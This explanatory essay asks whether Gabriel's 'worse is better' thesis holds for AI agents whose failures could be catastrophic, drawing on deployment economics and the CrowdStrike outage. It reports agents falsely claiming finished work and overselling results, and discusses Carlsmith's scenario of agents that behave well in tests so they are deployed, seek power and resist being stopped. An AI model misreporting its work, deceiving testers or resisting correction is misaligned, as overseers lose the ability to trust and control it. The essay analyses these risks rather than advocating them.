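# Does "worse is better" still hold for AI agents when failures are catastrophic or irreversible?

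## What does "worse is better" claim, and why is it applied to AI agents?

"Worse is better" is the thesis that software spreads faster and survives better when its designers put simplicity before correctness and completeness than when they insist on getting everything right first. The American computer scientist Richard Gabriel proposed it in 1990, when he had a company, Lucid, that sold tools for the programming language Lisp. His main examples were the operating system Unix and the programming language C, which had spread throughout computing while Lisp, which he considered the better language, had not.

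People now cite the thesis as a precedent in arguments about AI. Developers are releasing AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, with well-known faults, and people are adopting them anyway, much as they once adopted Unix. Whether the precedent is still useful when a failure could be catastrophic depends a good deal on Gabriel's argument, which is narrower than the slogan.

### Two styles of design

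In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, Gabriel contrasts two styles of design. He and most other Lisp designers had absorbed the first, "the right thing", which he also calls the MIT approach. The second is "worse is better", or the New Jersey approach, named after the state where Unix and C began. Designers in both camps want the same four qualities but differ over what to give up when those qualities conflict.

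| Quality | The right thing | Worse is better |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Interface and implementation should both be simple, but the interface matters more | Both should be simple, but the implementation matters more; this is the most important quality of all |
| Correctness | No incorrect behaviour of any kind | The design should be correct, but simplicity counts for slightly more |
| Consistency | As important as correctness; worth a little simplicity and completeness | Can give way to simplicity, though it is better to drop rare cases than to add complexity or inconsistency |
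| Completeness | The design covers all reasonably expected cases, and simplicity may not cut this back much | Can give way to any other quality, and must do so whenever the implementation would stop being simple |

Nobody in the New Jersey camp wants bugs, and Gabriel admits that he caricatured the style. His worked example shows more clearly what the ranking means in practice.

A program often uses a system call to have the operating system do something slow, such as sending text to a terminal. If an interrupt arrives during the call, for example because the user pressed a key, the system must save the program's state, handle the interrupt and then resume the program. The program counter, which records the instruction the program has reached, usually captures nearly all of that state. It doesn't during a system call, because the operating system has unfinished work of its own.

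MIT's operating system, ITS, had a full solution. Bawden's *PCLSRing* describes the rule behind it, that no process ever observes another process, or itself, partway through a system call. When an interrupt arrives during a call, the system either lets the call finish or backs out of it and has the program make the call again after the interrupt. If the call has already sent forty of a hundred characters to a terminal, nobody can take those forty back, so ITS overwrites the call's arguments to describe the remaining sixty, and the repeated call continues from there. The programmers of ITS had to write every call that might stop partway so that it could resume like this.

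Unix did much less. It ended the call, sometimes with an error code to show that the call had not done its job, and the program that made the call had to check for the code and try again. In Gabriel's story, a visitor from MIT dislikes this, and a Unix programmer answers that the right thing is too complex and that anyone can add the check. *Worse is Better is Worse*, which Gabriel wrote under the pseudonym Bourbaki to attack his own thesis, puts the MIT solution at a hundred or so pages of assembly code, in which small mistakes can cause serious errors. The Unix solution takes hardly any code, but programs crash when programmers forget the check. Unix moved the work of handling interrupted calls out of one program, which a few experts maintained, and into every program that other people wrote. Unix later gained an option to restart interrupted calls automatically, but some calls return the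 error regardless (Piumarta, 2009, *Interrupted system call?*).

### How the worse program wins

Gabriel argues that Unix spread because it was simple. A simple program needs little memory or speed and is easy to port, meaning to adapt to another kind of computer. Unix and C therefore worked fine even on the half of all computers that are worse than the median at any moment. He estimates that they gave people 50 to 80 percent of what they wanted from an operating system and a language. Where that was enough, people adopted them, and he likens the result to a virus. Users then came to expect less, and programmers grew used to sacrificing some safety and convenience for performance. Improvement came last, when there were many users to press for it, and it brings such a program to perhaps 90 percent of the right thing.

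The right thing, meanwhile, takes longer to finish. Gabriel says its last 20 percent takes 80 percent of the effort, and the finished system runs well only on the most sophisticated machines. By the time it is finished, its quality may not help much. Gabriel (1994) reports in *Lisp*, the longer paper from which the essay comes, that on three benchmarks from 1987 Lisp took between 0.90 and 1.07 times as long as C, although its code was 21 to 48 percent larger. The two were about equally fast, but many more compiler experts wanted to improve C. In *Is Worse Really Better?*, his 1992 defence of the thesis, Gabriel calls the argument evolutionary: a system that occupies and shapes a large territory before its rivals arrive has the advantage over them.

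### The first version has to be "basically good"

Gabriel says the first version is assured of spreading only if it is "basically good", a condition the slogan leaves out. He does not define the phrase, but Unix suggests a program that does the main job for most of its users and has gaps they can work around. He makes a similar point in a passage on Microsoft, reprinted by a business blog in 2006, where he writes that the company won with "junk with a core good idea" and then kept improving it.

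Gabriel also names a case that fails the condition. He writes that it would be wrong to conclude from the parable that C is the right vehicle for AI software, because the 50 percent solution has to be basically right and in this case it isn't. He was discussing which language to write AI programs in, at a time when commercial AI meant expert systems, and was not making a forecast about AI agents. Still, his example shows that whether a solution is basically right depends on its use, since C was good enough for writing Unix but, in his judgement, not for writing AI. Much of the code underneath today's neural networks is nonetheless in C++, a descendant of C. Gabriel had another kind of AI in mind, but it may also be hard to tell in advance which products will turn out to be basically good.

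Gabriel never decided whether worse is better. For a conference panel in 2000 he wrote two position papers under the title *Back to the Future*. *Is Worse (Still) Better?* argued against the thesis, and *Worse (Still) is Better!* argued for it. His sharpest criticism came earlier, under the name Bourbaki, when he argued that Unix never competed on equal terms with a better system. On the PDP-11, the cheap minicomputer where Unix first spread, the main alternative was far worse, and the superior systems ran on machines that cost several times as much. If he is right, Unix shows only that buyers accept flawed software when it is the best they can get at the price, not that they prefer it to sound software. That weaker claim may be enough for an argument about AI agents, since no thoroughly reliable general-purpose agent is on sale.

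### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, sets four requirements for inclusion. The system must work with little human oversight. It must pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things on a computer, and it must cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. The ability to act matters most here because an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only once a person follows it.

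An agent is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, which is different from being unreliable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that trades shares. If it is trying to make money but loses some because it misjudged a price, the result is unintended, but the cause is a mistake, not misalignment. Misaligned behaviour is competent behaviour with the wrong objective. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

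Carlsmith doubts that the line will always be easy to draw, and it is already hard to draw with current agents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished very hard or impossible tasks, in one example a request to change code that did not exist. This could be a plain error, or training could have produced a system that aims to make its work look finished. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from an AI safety organisation, describes a wider pattern of overselling work, playing down problems and stopping early, and counts it as mundane misalignment. This is very different from scheming against users, but it fits the definition if the cause is a wrong aim.

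### The analogy

The argument for applying Gabriel's thesis to AI agents is that people adopted unreliable software because it was cheap, available and good enough for most of what they wanted, and agents are also cheap, available and useful for a large part of many jobs. Unreliability alone will therefore not keep flawed agents out of use, and a developer who waits until its agent is right may find that a less careful rival already has the users. Extending the argument to misaligned agents also requires assuming that buyers will treat misaligned behaviour as they treat other defects, at least while the agent does useful work most of the time.

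*AI is Worse Is Better*, an essay written about a year after the launch of Devin, an early "AI software engineer", argues directly that the idea applies to AI. Critics at the time called AI-written code bloated, insecure and hard to maintain. The essay argues that it hardly matters whether they were right, because half of the right thing was already available for twenty dollars a month, and a survey of 730 software engineers had found that nearly three quarters used language models at least weekly. The essay extends the point to law, science and medicine. A doctor's advice is better than a chatbot's, but many people cannot reach or afford a doctor, and for them the chatbot may be the least bad choice, by the same comparison that favoured Unix on the PDP-11.

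The parallel is looser than the essay suggests. Gabriel's New Jersey designers prioritised a simple implementation and would accept an awkward interface to get it. A modern language model is close to the reverse, since its interface is ordinary language and its implementation fills data centres. The first step of Gabriel's mechanism, simple code that runs on weak machines, therefore does not carry over, though cheap access through the internet also helps the models spread. The later steps of early adoption, lowered expectations and repair after release carry over better.

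OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer, has followed much of that course. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it was adopted rapidly after its release in November 2025. It was released with many security flaws, and its developers had fixed some of them by the time the newsletter article *Agents Unleashed* appeared. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that it had a devoted following even though it could leak data, run unintended commands or be taken over by an attacker. Most of these early users were hobbyists, however, and a security executive told Goldman that large companies would be much slower to adopt it. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents of some kind, although experimenting takes little commitment. Only four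 of the 30 agents in the index had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

Developers also have reason to move quickly. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, wrote in 2026 that shipping fast with "okay quality" makes business sense for Anthropic, which can fix a product after launch and still be months ahead of its competitors. This reasoning closely resembles Gabriel's point about territory.

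Agents may be worse than worse-is-better software in one respect, because they can fail without signaling it. When Unix failed to complete a system call, it returned an error code, so a careful programmer could still write a sound program by handling the error. If an agent reports success on a task it has not done, the user has to check everything, which removes part of the reason for using an agent.

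Engineers who build agents expect defects to limit how widely agents are used. In *It's time to be right* (2026), Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services sorts agents by how often they go wrong and how serious the results are. He sees a large market for agents whose defects are frequent but trivial, but expects "basically nobody" to use agents whose defects are frequent and serious, except perhaps a few enthusiasts.

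The objection to the analogy is that Unix spread because its failures did little harm and its users could recover from them, whereas an agent with access to money, medical equipment or a power grid could do harm that no later fix undoes. Flawed software can kill in medicine and aviation, as it did in the 1980s through a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25. The law in these fields requires certification, which means that a regulator or independent body must approve a product before anyone may use it. On this view, either a similar requirement or the fear of such harm would keep flawed agents out of the places where they could do the most damage.

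## Does the thesis depend on failures being cheap and recoverable?

Software companies tolerate faults that an aircraft maker would not, and the usual explanation is that software failures do little harm. Michael O'Connor, a former flight-test engineer for the US Air Force, writes in an op-ed that developers can fix software much faster than anyone can rebuild a flawed aircraft prototype, and that software failures have so far rarely killed anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, criticizes AI developers for keeping the habits of consumer software, where a failure is an inconvenience, instead of learning from aviation, drug development and nuclear engineering, where failures are severe and irreversible.

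Turned against the use of Gabriel's thesis as a precedent for AI agents, this becomes an argument in five steps:

1. Releasing flawed software early works only if its failures cost little, people can undo them, and people notice them.
2. Some failures of AI agents will be catastrophic or irreversible.
3. So it is a mistake to release flawed agents early into uses where such failures could happen.
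4. The people who decide on a release will see the mistake and avoid it, or a regulator will stop them.
5. So flawed agents will not spread in those uses.

The opening claim is roughly right but too strong. The claim about AI agents is hard to deny, since an agent that can move money or delete files can already do things that nobody can reverse, though this doesn't show how often it happens. The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that early release is a mistake to the claim that people will avoid it.

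### Simplicity is not the problem

Gabriel's thesis combines keeping software simple with releasing it while it is still incorrect or incomplete. Only the tolerance of errors and the early release depend on failures doing little harm. Safety engineers also like simple designs, because a simple device has fewer ways to fail and an inspector can check more of it. For example, an interlock, a device that physically prevents a dangerous state whatever the software commands, may be just a switch in a circuit.

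Gabriel describes software that is both small and correct as the "diamond-like jewel", and his example is Scheme, a compact dialect of Lisp. He says such software takes forever to design and that most programmers could not make it run fast. A safety engineer might well accept those drawbacks. The New Jersey style also doesn't give much licence for error. The software consultant Kevlin Henney, in an interview with AgileConnection, reads its slight preference for simplicity over correctness as a minor trade-off that depends on context.

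The two camps do differ over what has to be simple. Unix kept its own code simple by leaving other programmers to check for interrupted calls. A safety engineer would count those checks as part of the system, and might conclude that the whole system was no simpler.

AI agents gain little from simplicity in any case. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that engineers make bridges and planes reliable partly by understanding the physical principles behind them and designing each part accordingly. Neural network developers instead search for a system that does well in training, and often cannot explain how it works. People who deploy agents therefore accept incorrect behaviour from a system that is also hard to inspect.

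### What repair after release requires

In Gabriel's account, a program spreads first and improves afterwards. It can spread as long as the people who choose it can tolerate its failures. For it to improve, a typical failure must also do little damage, so that users stay and the developer can withstand many such failures. People must be able to undo the failure and carry on from where they were, and somebody must notice it, or the next version will have the same fault.

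David Collingridge gave a very similar definition in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He called a decision highly corrigible, or easy to correct, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and the mistake has only small costs that they can quickly remove.

An interrupted system call on early Unix is easy to detect and recover from, because the call returns an error code and the program can repeat it almost immediately. If the programmer forgets to check for the error, the program may crash, but a crash is easy to notice and the user can usually restart.

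Many failures meet some of these conditions but not others. In 2015 Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles over a security flaw and had to mail every owner a USB drive, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm* (2018). Fixing the flaw was expensive but possible. An email sent to the wrong person usually does little harm, even though nobody can take it back.

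A failure can also destroy the means of repair. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, gives an example. NASA had built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent an update to help manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including a fix, and NASA never regained contact. Developers who plan to fix an agent after release similarly depend on being able to stop it, change it and see what it is doing.

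Noticing failures is the condition that people most easily take for granted. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) how an organisation can accidentally stop noticing them. In his example, a software executive worried about errors pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard, and the developers make the software fail silently. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same problems as before, and their experience probably gets worse over time because nobody fixes the hidden faults. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on human ratings has the same effect, since it rewards behaviour that looks good to the rater, including mistakes the rater overlooks. His other example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that took decades to appear, so no short laboratory test would have revealed it.

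Noticing a mistake does not guarantee recovery, either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software engineering agents recovered from their first mistake 76 percent of the time, whether or not they had noticed it. Users also don't always install fixes that already exist. Schneier's rule of thumb for ordinary software is that a quarter of users install a patch the day it comes out, a quarter within a month, a quarter within a year, and a quarter never.

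All this suggests that repair after release needs favourable conditions. But an irreversible failure stops improvement altogether only if it removes the people who would make the repair, or their ability to make it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. In its vocabulary, a fatal plane crash is terminal for the passengers, but the airline industry survives and can change its designs. Commercial flying became safer partly because investigators studied crashes.

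In his 1992 defence of the thesis, Gabriel lists automobiles alongside DOS, Unix and C as products that succeeded through worse is better. He does not say which flaws in cars he had in mind, and they may not have involved safety. But car failures can kill, and cars spread anyway. A product can therefore spread, and even improve, when its failures are serious, although minor failures make early release easier to defend and repair easier to carry out.

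### When releasing early pays

A made-up example shows how far the case for early release depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose that a developer can release a program now or spend longer removing its faults. Releasing now pays if

number of failures × cost of each failure < cost of delay.

Suppose delaying a release would cost $10 million and prevent 100 failures. If each failure costs $1,000, the total is $100,000, and the developer should release without the delay. If each costs $1 billion, the total is $100 billion, and waiting is far cheaper. The break-even point is $100,000 per failure. At $1 billion per failure, early release pays only if the delay would prevent fewer than 0.01 expected failures, which is about a 1% chance of a single failure.

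Delay can also do great harm. If a medical program would save lives, people die while its developer perfects it, and a figure for lost sales does not include those deaths. High stakes therefore favour waiting only when the failures would do more harm than the delay.

Schneier describes two engineering traditions. Makers of planes, drugs, buildings and medical devices try to "get it right the first time", with long testing, licensed engineers and certification. They accept that this is slow and expensive, and that every later change has to go through the same process. Software companies release a product, wait for someone to find its weaknesses and then patch them. Both approaches are reasonable given how much harm failures have usually done in each trade. Schneier worries that because computers are now inside cars, pacemakers and power plants, software made to be patched after release is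 running products that need to be right the first time.

He thinks security engineers do not know how to get complex connected systems right the first time, so he does not recommend going back to that approach. In his view they have to patch quickly while finding ways to limit the damage when something fails. If nobody can build a thoroughly reliable agent, high stakes will not make developers produce the right thing, but developers who take the stakes seriously can still keep the agent out of dangerous uses or restrict what it can do there.

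The calculation so far adds up losses as if the developer could always recover and carry on. That assumption doesn't hold for ruin, meaning a failure after which nobody can carry on. If each release has an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1 percent, the chance of survival is 99.9 percent for one release, but falls to about 50 percent over 693 releases and 37 percent over 1,000. Keeping a 99 percent chance of surviving all 1,000 would require a risk of about one in 100,000 per release.

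A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A developer with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophic failure per release has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 releases without one, and might then conclude that there was never any risk. Ruling out a risk that large with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 clean releases, and a developer who did face that risk would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through that many without a catastrophic failure.

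Morone and Woodhouse (1988) examine a real case of this problem in *Averting Catastrophe*. They ask whether luck or the country's own protections explain why dangerous civilian technologies, such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals, had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls. The absence of a catastrophe cannot settle this question, so one has to look at what the protections did.

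The 37 percent figure is based on a constant risk, which is pessimistic if developers learn. If they halved the risk after every 100 releases, the chance of surviving 1,000 releases would be about 82 percent, and it would hardly drop after that. Long-run survival therefore depends heavily on whether developers can reduce the risk of ruin by studying less severe failures.

### Failures that spread

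Carlsmith gives a reason to expect less room for such learning with advanced AI than with earlier technology. When a bridge fails or a plane crashes, he writes, the harm is "limited, contained, and passive". An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, by contrast, spreads and becomes harder to contain as it goes. He thinks a highly capable AI agent that seeks power in unintended ways would be more like the virus, because it could use its abilities, perhaps including copying itself, to gain more power and resist attempts to stop it.

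Trial and error then becomes much more dangerous. Most technologies that are safe today went through many errors first, including plane crashes and rocket explosions, and people could tolerate those errors because each one ended. Carlsmith illustrates the higher standard with a virus that could kill nearly everyone. A building that stores such a virus should withstand even a nuclear attack, which nobody expects of a bridge, because such an attack is too likely to ignore. He adds that humanity's record with the most dangerous laboratories and nuclear weapons is far from comforting.

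This argument doesn't cover every irreversible failure. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, the loss is permanent, but the harm is contained and passive, as in a crash. Carlsmith is writing about agents that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or persuasion, make plans and understand how power works. In 2021 he estimated about a 5 percent chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. But by the arithmetic above, even a small probability of ruin is a serious objection to releasing repeatedly and seeing what happens.

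Bostrom had ruled out trial and error for the most extreme cases two decades earlier. He defines an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. With such a risk, he writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must anticipate the danger and pay to prevent it instead of seeing what happens and limiting the damage. He also warns that our habits and institutions may mislead us, because they developed through experience of disasters like Chernobyl and Bhopal, which humanity as a whole survived.

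His conclusion follows almost from the definition, so it does not show that any particular release is dangerous. Carlsmith makes this point in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) with the example of drinking a bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, you will not learn from the mistake, but you drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. The inability to learn from a failure matters only if there is some real chance of that failure.

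The sociologist Steve Fuller argued in a 2016 article for IEET, a technology ethics institute, that humans are neither powerful enough to build a weapon that would annihilate humanity nor too weak to recover from their design errors. Humanity has recovered from every error so far, but this record is less reassuring than it looks, because a species that had failed to recover would not be around to discuss it. The record also includes no technology that could act against attempts to contain it.

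### Learning from weaker systems

The best reply to Carlsmith and Bostrom is that developers do not have to learn from catastrophes, because weaker AI systems come first and their failures are mostly survivable. Carlsmith concedes this in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, although he is worried about catastrophe himself. Developers might catch an AI attempting to take over and study why it tried, and they can run experiments. People sometimes get a complex project right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in less dangerous settings that are similar enough.

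The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes a similar view, and expects developers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Others quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability* add that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to find and fix the problem. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) turns this idea into a strategy. It compares early, very capable AI systems to a child's first attempt at bowling, where the child's aim is poor but bumpers along the gutters keep the ball in the lane. Developers who cannot be sure of building an aligned model would likewise prioritize safeguards that let them catch a misaligned one and correct it.

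Flight testing is a well-developed version of the same approach. Every aircraft has an envelope, the range of speeds, heights and other conditions in which it can fly safely. O'Connor explains that testers start in the middle of the envelope, where they trust the design most. They taxi slowly, then fast, and the first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. They then move towards the limits step by step, and the results determine what ordinary pilots may do.

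For this to work with AI, a weaker system has to fail in ways that resemble the failures of a stronger one, people have to notice those failures, and the lesson has to carry over to the stronger system before anyone deploys it. The harm from the trial itself also has to stay limited, which isn't guaranteed. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, the 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

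Yudkowsky mainly doubts that the lessons will carry over well enough. He describes the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers on Earth and knew the relevant physics very well, but it still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, built up during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky also argues that a single attempt can include many survivable failures even if the failure of the whole attempt is not survivable. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but its founders may get only one chance to make the company succeed.

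Readers of *Irretrievability* disagreed about whether the post answers Christiano at all. Yudkowsky accepts that developers learn something from experiments, and the dispute is over whether they learn enough. One commenter called this a quantitative disagreement about how much carries over, which the post's historical examples cannot resolve. That seems right, since the moon landing, where careful preparation was enough, and the Mars Observer, where it fell short, don't show which outcome is more likely with AI.

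People may also have some influence over how often everything depends on a single attempt. Carlsmith links the first "critical try" to the moment when an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it chose to. He thinks we should try to keep any single system from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. It would be harder to stop a group of agents that could act together from reaching it, particularly if people relied on some of those agents to restrain the others.

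The reply is therefore strong, and it may be sufficient for the ordinary failures of today's agents. But it supports the kind of trial and error that test pilots use, keeping an aircraft within tight limits until there is evidence that it can safely do more. Gabriel's developer instead gives the program to everyone and improves it after it has spread. A company that cites learning from weaker systems as its reason for releasing an agent widely, with broad permissions, is using an argument that supports a more careful approach than its own.

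### Unwise is not the same as unlikely

Gabriel predicts that worse-is-better software will spread, and he also advises that it is often better to release half of the right thing first and improve it later. Severe and irreversible failures are a good reason to reject that advice, but they are evidence against the prediction only if they change what developers and buyers do.

People sometimes reject products that fail dangerously. Carlsmith remarks that if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Similarly, if house-cleaning robots tended to kill the family cat, their makers would have trouble selling them. Agents that fail often and visibly will probably meet the same resistance, and Brooker also expects this for agents with frequent and serious defects.

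Carlsmith is more worried about agents that behave well enough to be attractive. An agent with a small chance of doing something catastrophic may look excellent to everyone who tries it, and those who profit from releasing it may not bear the harm. Suppose that a hundred companies each make ten releases, and that each release has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining everyone. Each company has a 99 percent chance of causing no disaster and could reasonably feel that it was being careful, but the chance that all thousand releases are safe is 37 percent.

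## Would the cost of failure deter those who deploy AI agents?

There is a good case that it would. People stop buying things that keep hurting them, and Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects them to become more cautious as failures become more serious. Safety failures are also expensive for the company responsible. By his figures, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A bad enough failure could even kill the people who approved the release, along with their families, so they have a strong reason to prevent it, just as everyone working on a doomsday virus has a strong reason to contain it.

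Carlsmith suggests that self-driving cars may come into wide use too late, because companies will hold them back even after they are safer than human drivers.

Boeing put the 737 MAX into service even though a crash was always going to be very costly. The cost of a failure deters people only if they think the failure is likely enough to worry about and expect to pay for it themselves.

### Why people might deploy a flawed agent anyway

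Carlsmith models the decision to deploy as a simple weighing of costs and benefits. The people deciding believe there is some probability *p* that the agent will seriously misbehave. Written as a formula, they deploy it if

(1 − *p*) × benefit if it behaves + *p* × (benefit if it misbehaves − cost to them)

is greater than the value of their next best option, such as testing it for longer. The benefit in the second term need not be zero. An agent that will eventually misbehave can make money or help to cure a disease before then, and its developer may expect to contain the damage.

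To show how tempting a useful agent could be, Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people and would take power if that got them more food. But they can design vaccines and plan winning election campaigns. In a pandemic, people would face enormous pressure to use them, and anyone who refused might lose out to a rival who didn't. As people relied on them more, the chimpanzees would have more chances to take power.

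Good behaviour in tests makes such an agent harder to turn down, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Even a careless developer will test an agent at length and catch the obvious failures. But testers cannot reproduce every situation the agent will meet after release, particularly if it can gain new abilities on the job. An agent with long-term aims of its own might also behave well in tests so that people deploy it and it gains more influence. Developers may catch clumsy attempts at deception by early systems, but Carlsmith doubts this will prepare them for systems that deceive too well for people to detect.

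Even a developer who judges the risk correctly may accept too much of it, because much of the harm would be an externality, meaning it would fall on other people. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters bear little of the damage from their own emissions. An important difference, he says, is that an AI catastrophe could be immediate and could harm the decision-makers personally. But this may not deter them, since any single release may add little to the total danger, and people have often risked their lives for power or scientific discovery.

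Competition further weakens deterrence. Time spent on safety can't be spent on making an agent more capable, so a developer that would otherwise have been careful may cut corners to keep its lead. Its rivals then have to take more risk too, which puts more pressure on the first developer. Carlsmith doesn't claim that this always happens. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet they haven't kept lowering their safety standards to beat each other, perhaps because regulation, legal liability and the market prevent it. If so, the drug industry is evidence that deterrence can work, but with strong support from the law.

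The number of developers matters too, because one developer's mistake may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose twenty developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous agent safe and deploying it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. In practice, developers use similar methods and read the same research, so their mistakes will tend to coincide. That lowers the chance that anyone deploys the agent, but if one developer does, many others probably will too.

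Carlsmith has highly capable agents in mind, but his points about usefulness and externalities apply to any product that nearly always works well and occasionally does great harm to outsiders.

### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

The usual remedy for an externality is to let the victims sue, so that the company pays for the harm. This fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a party judgment proof if it cannot pay the full amount for which a court finds it liable.

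A company with assets *w* that is liable for harm *h* pays the smaller of the two. If *w* is smaller and the probability of the harm is *p*, the company's expected loss is *p* × *w*, while society's is *p* × *h*. The company therefore decides as if the harm could never exceed its assets.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion can make $1 billion in profit by deploying an agent that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm.

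| | The firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1 percent chance | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Chance of harm at which a $1 billion gain breaks even | 10 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Value of a safeguard that halves the 1 percent chance | $50 million | $5 billion |

The firm deploys the agent because it stands to gain ten times what it expects to lose, and it would still do so if the chance of disaster were 9 percent. It would also turn down a $100 million safeguard that is worth $5 billion to society as a whole. The firm would make these choices even if everyone there judged the risk correctly.

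The table counts the firm's profit as the agent's only benefit. Customers usually gain too, and if they gained more than $9 billion, deploying the agent would be worth the risk for society as well as for the firm. But the firm would deploy it either way, because it counts neither the customers' gains nor most of the victims' losses.

A company with several businesses can also widen the gap by putting the risky one into a subsidiary that owns very little. The largest technology companies, however, are worth more than $1 trillion on the stock market, so a harm of that size should deter them much more than it would deter a start-up.

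### What the CrowdStrike outage cost CrowdStrike

A failure of ordinary software gives some idea of how much of the cost falls on the vendor. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and detects attacks. On July 19, 2024, it released a faulty update that disrupted more than 8 million Windows computers at airlines, banks, retailers and other businesses (Fortune, 2024). Delta Air Lines, the worst affected airline, canceled 7,000 flights (KSL, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

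Delta puts its losses at over $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company should owe less than $10 million, and asked why other airlines had recovered so much faster. Delta sued in October 2024. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* describes CrowdStrike's defence that its contract with Delta and Georgia law cap any damages. In May 2025 a judge let most of the claims go ahead, noting Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. If Delta is right, the prospect of a worldwide outage did not lead CrowdStrike to take a precaution that would have cost almost nothing. The case was still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, at the time CrowdStrike (2026) published its quarterly report for the period to April 2026.

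Other plaintiffs have had less success. In June 2025 a federal court dismissed a class action by airline passengers, holding that the federal law that deregulated the airlines overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike press release, 2025). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. Shareholders accused CrowdStrike of concealing inadequate testing, but a judge found that they had not plausibly alleged misleading statements or an intent to defraud (Insurance Journal, *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage*, 2026). Passengers may still recover something from Delta, because a judge has revived some of their claims against the airline (Caulder, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

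The outage has so far cost CrowdStrike little relative to its revenue. By the figures in CrowdStrike's *Current Report* (2026), the cost was $75 million in the six months to July 2025, net of insurance, or about 3 percent of revenue. In the same months of 2026 it was under $4 million, partly because of a net recovery of $14.5 million in the second quarter. CrowdStrike's settlement offers to customers were too small to matter to its accounts, and its insurers cover all of them. These figures leave out the incentives it gave customers after the outage to keep their business, and it could still have to pay Delta a large sum.

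Most customers seem to have stayed. CrowdStrike reported revenue growth of 22 percent for the year to January 2026, down from 29 percent the year before. The outage may explain some of the slowdown, though fast-growing companies usually slow down anyway. Growth returned to 28 percent in the quarter to October 2026, which the chief executive called the best in the company's history, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

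The losses therefore seem to have fallen mainly on customers and their passengers, although it is unclear who ended up paying. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer is refusing to cover United's losses from the outage because, the insurer says, third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

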